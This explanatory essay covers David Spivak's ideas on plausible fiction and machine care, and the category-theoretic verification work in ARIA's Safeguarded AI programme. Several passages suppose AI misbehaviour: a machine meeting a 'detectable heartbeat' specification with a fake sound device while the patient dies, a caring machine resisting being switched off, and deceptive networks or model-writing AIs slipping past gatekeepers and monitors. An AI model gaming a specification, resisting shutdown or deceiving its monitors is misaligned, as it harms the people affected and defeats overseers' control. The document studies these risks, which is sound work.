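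Critch's talk, "Philosophy with a Deadline", was about the same transition. Automation may put much of the world under the control of non-human decision-making processes, and Critch asked how long people have to choose a philosophy for those processes and which one they want. Hirsh summarises the talk's question as how to coordinate so that the teams behind AI breakthroughs are likely to have thought about the risks.

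Spivak had made a similar point before Critch, on a slide called "Philosophy with a lifeline". He said the AI transition is coming "like water rolling down a hill", so philosophers should name a plausible future that is compatible with people and that people can work towards. Both men wanted the thinking done in advance, but Critch was relying on the teams that build AI being able to change course, and Spivak on a good description of the future attracting enough people to bring it about.

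### Plausible fiction

Three years later, Spivak proposed a way for such descriptions to work. He calls it plausible fiction, and he gave it four rules in a blog post, Topos Institute's *Plausible fiction* (2024):

- The story starts from the world as it is now, without distortion.
- It ends in a future that the author wants.
- Everything in between is consistent with the laws of nature and with how societies behave.
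- It invites its readers to take part.

Any such story has gaps where it does not explain how one stage leads to the next. A collaborator fills a gap with a shorter plausible fiction, which has smaller gaps, and so on until each remaining step is something a person can do. If a gap looks impossible to fill, people lose interest in the story. Spivak conjectures that filling the gaps is enough to make a plausible fiction come true.

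He compares this to proving a theorem, with the desired future as the conjecture and the stages on the way as lemmas, the smaller results that together imply it. In *How should one govern a plausible fiction platform?* (2024), an outline for a talk that October, he sets out to "prove" that he can cook dinner. Proving that he has a recipe and each of its ingredients is enough. He has no carrots, so he must now prove that he can get to the store and that the store has carrots.

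The outline also describes an online market for proofs, designed with Quinn Dougherty, a researcher in formal verification. Users post bounties for mathematical statements written for a proof checker such as Lean. Suppose someone posts a $1 million bounty on the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Alice finds a proof that works if two lemmas are true. She files it privately and offers public bounties of $100,000 for the first lemma and $150,000 for the second. If other people prove both, the system completes her proof and pays her the $1 million, which leaves her $750,000 ahead. If they prove only the first, she loses $100,000.

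Alice must keep her proof private until then. Otherwise Bob could copy it, replace the first lemma with an equivalent statement and file the result as his own. Alice would have to split the million with him and would still owe the bounty on the second lemma. No program can reliably detect that the two versions are equivalent.

The market works because a computer can check that the lemmas imply the theorem. Plans are harder to check. Proving every lemma makes the theorem certain, but a plan made of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. Unlike a proved lemma, a step that the planner has checked can also fail later, for example because the store sells out of carrots.

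Spivak acknowledges that the theory is incomplete. He hopes that category theory will supply a formal system for joining plausible fictions, but in the blog post he calls this a gap in his own fiction. In November 2024 he gave a talk, *Plausible Fiction* (2024), at a workshop on naturalistic approaches to AI at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. He wrote in the abstract that the mathematics would be correct, but that its connection to the real world was "currently only fiction".

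The next month, in an MIT talk also called *Plausible Fiction* (2024), he suggested using operads as the foundation for gap-filling. A language model could turn a written story into a formal diagram, and people and perhaps robots could then fill in or carry out its open parts.

He also told the MIT audience that he had turned down a grant from a company that combined AI with robotics. He had asked two people at the company to imagine that the work had succeeded and robots were brilliant, and to describe a good future with such robots in it. One suggested a world like the film *Wall-E*, in which robots would help people scavenge. The other was sure that robots would be useful in many ways, but had no good answer when Spivak asked whether the world overall would be better.

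From this he drew a test for any project, based on whether its success would make good or bad futures easier to imagine. The test is simple to apply, but the answer depends heavily on who is imagining, and two replies in one conversation are limited evidence. Spivak asked the audience whether people could abuse his own platform, noted that somebody might use it to kill all mosquitoes, and did not claim that it would pass the test.

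With Alexis Spivak he has since founded a company, Weve, which he says is developing a "social manifestation tool" based on plausible fiction.

### Care

By 2024 Spivak had come to think that his earlier mathematics left out something important. In *All my relations* he described two attempts to model how people make sense of the world together. In the first, each person has a database in their head, and the problem is to translate between databases. In the second, people are dynamical systems, and the information that flows between them may change how they are connected. He called the mathematics of the second attempt beautiful but "still missing" care, which he compared to voltage in an electric circuit, with intelligence as the current. He said there was no need to commit to excitement or doom about AGI, since both are rooted in care.

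In other talks from these years, Spivak placed AI in a longer history. In *The Fabric of Knowledge*, an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he discussed AI's effect on human thinking and its possible role in the evolution of intelligence. In *Accounting for our inventiveness*, a March 2026 talk to mathematical biologists, he argued that living things have learned to direct energy ever more precisely, from the first cells to computers that route trillions of voltages. He suggested that people might take a sense of direction from such trends. This resembles his 2021 idea of aligning with what creates us and has the same weakness, because a trend can continue without being good for people.

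Spivak's fullest statement on AI is the essay *Who cares about a computation?* (August 2026). Before "computer" meant a machine, it meant a person, often a woman, who calculated for a living. Alan Turing reduced this work to a few operations: reading a symbol, replacing it, turning the page and keeping track of one's place. He left out why the person did the work so carefully. Spivak accepts this omission because care was irrelevant to Turing's problem, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat the model as a picture of the whole person.

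Spivak has no theory of care, but he provisionally describes it as seeing a possibility for something and staying faithful to that possibility even when one's models, measurements and goals turn out to be wrong. If people put a computer in charge of a patient and tell it that success means detecting a heartbeat, it might install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Another rule could forbid this, but Spivak argues that no particular objective captures everything a carer responds to.

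The example also bears on formal verification, although Spivak does not make the connection in his essay. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists him in a Topos team on Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove that AI systems meet a specification, a formal statement of acceptable behaviour. If the specification required only a detectable heartbeat, the computer with the sound device would meet it, and a proof of this would be valid. People can correct a specification that no longer fits, but only if someone notices the problem, and on Spivak's account present-day computers do not care enough to look for it.

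Spivak's evidence about current language models comes from his own use of them. He writes that, as of 2026, "they do a poor job unless I keep on them", and that an exchange goes badly when he stops caring about it. Less supervision might be enough for another user or a better model. But his argument does not really depend on this, because he grants that computers can already pursue a goal doggedly through setbacks, and claims that the goal still comes from a person.

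Spivak bets that somebody will eventually build a machine that cares, which he calls a "careputer". He imagines an AI responsible for the servers it runs on. Besides tracking their condition, the AI would have to be bothered by damage to them, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. He does not know how to specify this. He describes the question of what it would take for a machine to want anything as adjacent to alignment, which is usually about making a machine do what people want.

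For a safety researcher, the example is alarming. Spivak says evolution made care hard to override, and a machine with a similar attachment to its own servers might resist people who tried to switch it off, a possibility he does not discuss. He does acknowledge that care is not the same as goodness, and gives Hitler as an example. He argues that Hitler's care failed on its own terms, because Jews were not what held Germany back, so persecuting them could never have produced the thriving country Hitler wanted. This argument addresses cruelty that rests on a factual mistake, but not a person or machine that wants something cruel without being mistaken about the facts.

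The essay ends by calling for an "accounting system for care", which would show who saw the potential in a project and kept returning to it. B. Scot Rousse, whom Spivak thanks for comments on the essay, had been more cautious about formal methods. In slides based on joint work in progress with Spivak, Rousse (2025) defines caring as an attunement to what matters that "resists complete formalization". He also warns that talk of "values" can detach people from the caring those values came from. An accounting system could still capture part of what care does, but if Rousse is right, it could never replace the carer's judgment. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) also takes up care, arguing that technologies reshape the people who invent them and that technologists should question their assumptions about cognition and agency.

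In his essay, Spivak considers worry about job loss and social instability justified. He calls the paperclip machine "scary", but he gives no estimate of the risk of human extinction and urges readers to focus on neither "doom and gloom" nor hype. He does not discuss regulation in the essay, and none of the talks he lists up to September 2026 has regulation or existential risk in its title. He comes closest to discussing regulation in the October 2024 outline, where he asks how to govern his own proposed platform and leaves the question to the audience.

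## Category-theoretic world models in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Companies test an AI model before release by giving it a finite set of prompts and looking for unsafe answers. These tests can reveal problems, but they give little assurance about prompts that nobody tried. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of ARIA's programme, David Dalrymple (2024) asked for a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. A proof can establish such a limit even when there are infinitely many conditions, which is too many to test.

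### A certified grid controller

One of Dalrymple's candidate applications was a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Proving anything about the controller requires a world model, an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world in which it will act. For the grid, this model would cover the power stations, lines, batteries and customers. AI models would help engineers write it, for instance by extracting figures from spreadsheets and technical drawings, and teams of people would audit the result.

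The next step is a specification, which might cap the yearly probability of a blackout that would not have happened if the controller had done nothing. The specification has to refer to the grid, because a rule about only the controller's inputs and outputs, such as one requiring similar answers to similar readings, cannot express physical harm.

An AI system then trains a neural network to run the grid, and another searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. Checking the certificate takes little computation, and the checker is small enough for people to verify, so nobody has to trust the AI that does the searching. The "gatekeeper" admits the controller only if the certificate passes. Dalrymple also wanted a monitor to compare incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller to take over when verification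 of the main one fails. The backup would be less efficient but safe in a wider range of situations.

Dalrymple's ambitions extended beyond grids. In an interview that the mathematician John Baez (2025) quotes in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, he describes a "critical period in the middle", when AI systems are too dangerous to release but people can still contain them. The workflow would let people use such systems to design narrower, certified ones. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival powers could rationally agree to restrict the systems to this use if doing so led to safety within about 15 years and preserved more than about 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

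### Why categories

An electricity grid has voltages that vary continuously, switches that are on or off, demand that is partly random and, in this plan, a neural network controlling it. Engineers have good mathematical languages for each of these, such as differential equations and Markov processes, but no single one suits them all. The models also need to connect across subjects. Dalrymple's example is a lockdown, which belongs in a model of an epidemic but changes the demand for electricity.

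He therefore wanted a language in which people could define other modelling languages and join models written in them. It had to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Nora Ammann makes the most direct case for categories in the programme's second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026 after she had become director. She argues that circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places) and the syntax trees of computer programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one foundation can cover them all, though she calls this a bet.

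A model of a grid also goes out of date whenever someone installs solar panels. Software developers manage such changes with version control, which compares lines of text. Ammann wants a system that compares the mathematical objects themselves, so that when two edits conflict it can identify the constraint they violate. The last reason is reuse. At a workshop in December 2023, participants asked whether safety proofs for components could combine into a proof for the whole system. If they could, an operator who replaced a battery would only have to prove that the new battery met its contract and that the contract fitted the rest of the grid.

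### Topos and the double operadic theory

David Jaz Myers leads "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", one of the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. His team is Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind, Spivak and James Fairbanks (University of Florida). Libkind, Myers and Lynch wrote the proposal, according to *Category Theorists in AI*, and moved to Britain to join Topos Research UK, the Topos Institute's new branch in Oxford. Evan Patterson, Tim Hosgood, Kevin Carlson and Brendan Fong work on CatColab, Topos's software for building formal models collaboratively. The institute demonstrated it to other teams in Bristol in August 2025.

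Spivak contributes indirectly to the public case for the programme. His colleagues build on his mathematics, and Ammann's reading list includes his textbook with Fong. The arguments for applying that mathematics to AI safety come from Dalrymple, Ammann, Myers and others.

Spivak's wiring diagrams describe how to connect systems, but engineers also need to compare them. Suppose a battery has two cells holding a and b units of charge, and the grid sends u units, split equally between them. A planner may prefer a simpler model that tracks only the total charge. Adding a and b translates the detailed model into the simpler one. The simpler model is a faithful summary of the detailed one because updating the cells and then adding them gives a + b + u, the same result as adding them first and then updating the total.

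In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) point out that the operadic approach, including Spivak's 2013 work, leaves out such maps between systems. Later work added them only for systems with identical interfaces. Libkind and Myers use a double category, which has one kind of arrow between interfaces for connecting systems and another for comparing them. Its squares record when a comparison is compatible with a connection. In the battery example, connecting the detailed battery to a grid and then simplifying it gives the same result as simplifying it before connecting it.

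This matters for proofs because people can often verify the simple model when the detailed one is too large. If a planner proves that the total never exceeds 80 units, then a + b never exceeds 80 in the detailed model either. But the comparison carries over only properties that the simple model can express, so the proof doesn't show that each individual cell is safe. One cell could hold 70 units and the other 10, and the simple model would represent this the same way as 40 in each.

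By February 2025, the philosopher David Corfield, whom the programme also funds, had described the theory as "at the centre of our approach" in his slides *Category-theoretic systems theory* (2025).

### Composing guarantees

Since well-behaved devices can form an unsafe loop, Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, compose guarantees as well as equations. Each component comes with a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Two things need proving about it:

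- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring also requires a proof. The components' guarantees and the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings must together imply each component's assumption. The components' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantee.

In a simple example, two neighbouring grids each have a target frequency. Each second, a grid's deviation from its target halves, and then the disturbance from its neighbour is added. A deviation of up to 2 units counts as safe, and the safety proof assumes disturbances of up to 1. Under that assumption, a safe grid stays safe, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2. If each grid passes on half its deviation, the disturbance is guaranteed to be at most 1, as the proof assumes, so the pair stays safe. If each passes on its full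 deviation, the disturbance is only guaranteed to be at most 2, and the proof fails.

Each grid is safe only if the other is, but the argument is not circular, because outputs again depend only on present states. If both grids are safe now, both outputs are within bounds now, so both grids are safe a second later, and so on.

Engineers usually also want disturbances to die away. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like stored energy that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. Take again the device whose state obeys x′ = −x + u, and let its energy be x². Since 2xu is never more than x² + u²,

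rate of change of x² = −2x² + 2xu ≤ u² − x².

With no input, the energy falls. An input can add at most its own square. Now connect two such devices, with states x and y, in a loop. If each passes on double its state, the inputs are 2y and 2x, and the bounds add up to

rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ (4y² − x²) + (4x² − y²) = 3(x² + y²).

This bound does not show that the loop is stable, and in fact the loop's state grows without limit. If each device passes on half its state, the bound becomes −¾(x² + y²), so the total energy must fall and the loop is stable. Capucci and Myers track what the wiring feeds back with a term they call the slack. Composition preserves stability only if the energy the components lose exceeds the slack.

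The check can also fail for a stable loop. Suppose x passes on 2x, but y passes on only a quarter of its state. A signal halves each time it goes round the loop, so the loop settles. Yet adding the two bounds gives 3x² − (15/16)y², which can be positive. Counting the first device's energy eight times fixes this, because the rate of change of 8x² + y² is at most −4x² − ½y², which is negative except at rest. The composition rule confirms that this weight works but does not supply it. On a real grid, a person or a program would have to search for suitable functions. Ammann hopes AI can do this, by training neural networks to act as certificates.

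Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for comparisons, so a certificate for a simple model carries over to any detailed model that maps to it, as with the battery's total charge. In practice, the double operadic theory makes it possible to extend proofs from parts to wholes and from simple models to detailed ones. But the paper covers only this kind of stability and properties that must hold at every moment. It leaves requirements such as "power returns after every outage" to future work, along with software that applies the method to real models.

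### The pivot

In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled a large machine-learning project that would have adapted frontier models for the workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities he had meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed without the project, and he thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work, about 30% of the programme's budget, went to the mathematical tools.

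The theory side narrowed at the same time. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that all but a few teams of category theorists had been "cut off from the main project" and could do as they liked. Myers had been supposed to integrate all their formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. The remaining work was software for programming with categories, the double operadic theory and some example applications. Baez was an outsider reporting from conversations, and he apologised for any errors. ARIA's project list marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, including Topos's. This is compatible with his account, because a team can keep its funding without working on the main project.

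Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, set out the new direction in her May 2026 thesis. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. Grid control and scientific modelling would follow as the tools matured. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

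Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the tools to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. The new foundation would represent uncertain knowledge that people can assemble from parts, and AI agents would use it most. The comparison suits the programme because it draws on Spivak, who began with databases. Codd's model succeeded because companies built products on it over many years, and Ammann likewise expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

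Baez wrote that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to finish a 300-page account of the whole theory by September 2026. It is unclear whether they did. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages as an intended output. It also invites rolling applications for cybersecurity work.

### Objections and replies

A proof that a grid controller is safe applies only to the modelled grid. If the engineers leave out a way for power lines to fail, the controller can cause a blackout while its certificate remains valid. Dalrymple proposes human auditing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, with the backup controller in reserve. These measures help, but a monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and the backup's guarantee also depends on a model. Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust increasingly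 depends on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

In a comment on Baez's August 2025 post, a reader called Alex doubted that filtering a neural network's output would be enough, because networks can be deceptive. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing a box for the genie and was not concerned with the genie's design. This is a good answer for the controller, since a sound certificate covers whatever the controller might do within the model. It is a weaker answer for the AI that helps write the model, because that AI could leave out something crucial. Ammann includes this problem among her open questions, noting that how much the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

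Other systems may be too complicated to model at all. Dalrymple partly concedes this in his criteria for early applications, which exclude subjects that scientists do not understand well and systems too sensitive to their starting conditions. He wanted problems that are hard because they have many parts, since composition should help most there. Ammann goes further, suggesting that for scientific models of the climate or the economy, the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is a much weaker promise. Ink & Switch, a software lab taking part in the programme, calls failure to achieve all the goals "the likely outcome" in *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, though it expects to produce useful open-source components either way.

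A newer doubt is whether verification needs a new foundation. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca describes several companies that already combine AI with formal verification, some of them using the existing proof assistant Lean. Harmonic's AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalising a low-level language for Nvidia's chips in Lean. These examples make it plausible that category theory is unnecessary for verifying software, though Fonseca does not draw that conclusion.

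Ammann replies that today's proof tools were built for human users. She wants thousands of times more proof material, many agents working in parallel on their own copies, and a database that accepts a change only with a proof that it breaks nothing. These are good reasons for new infrastructure, but engineers could build much of it around Lean. The case for category theory is stronger where a proof must combine software with physical equations and random events, as it must for a power grid. The programme has chosen to begin with cybersecurity, where existing methods already have their best results. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that world models need category theory.

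Baez is uneasy about how the mathematics will be used. He declined to join the programme and watches it with "profoundly mixed emotions". His own methods for joining systems, which he now uses in models of epidemics, helped inspire the double operadic theory, so he knows that mathematics applied to something harmless can also be used elsewhere. He rejects developing powerful tools and waiting to see how they are used, because that seems to him like avoiding responsibility. But working only on safe and beautiful subjects, such as the mathematics of music, also feels to him like shirking.

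Capucci replied to him, describing the work as "next-gen control theory" and arguing that better management of electricity grids would do a great deal for the ecological transition. He also argued that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out harmful uses, so they should encourage good ones and be politically active. Spivak took no part in that exchange. Another mathematician, Tom Leinster, was suspicious of ARIA itself because of its management jargon and apparent links to the military and intelligence world. Corfield replied that he had seen nothing troubling from inside the programme.

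Dalrymple's plan supports part of Baez's worry. A method for building AI that reliably obeys any specification will also work for a harmful one, and Dalrymple wrote that the machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded. He therefore wanted to keep that work in a secure institution with strict control over publication. After the pivot, the programme's main product is an open-source toolkit, which Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use to train their next models in formal reasoning. He sees this as a gain for both sides, since better models would make the toolkit more useful, but it also means that a safety programme would help make frontier models more capable.
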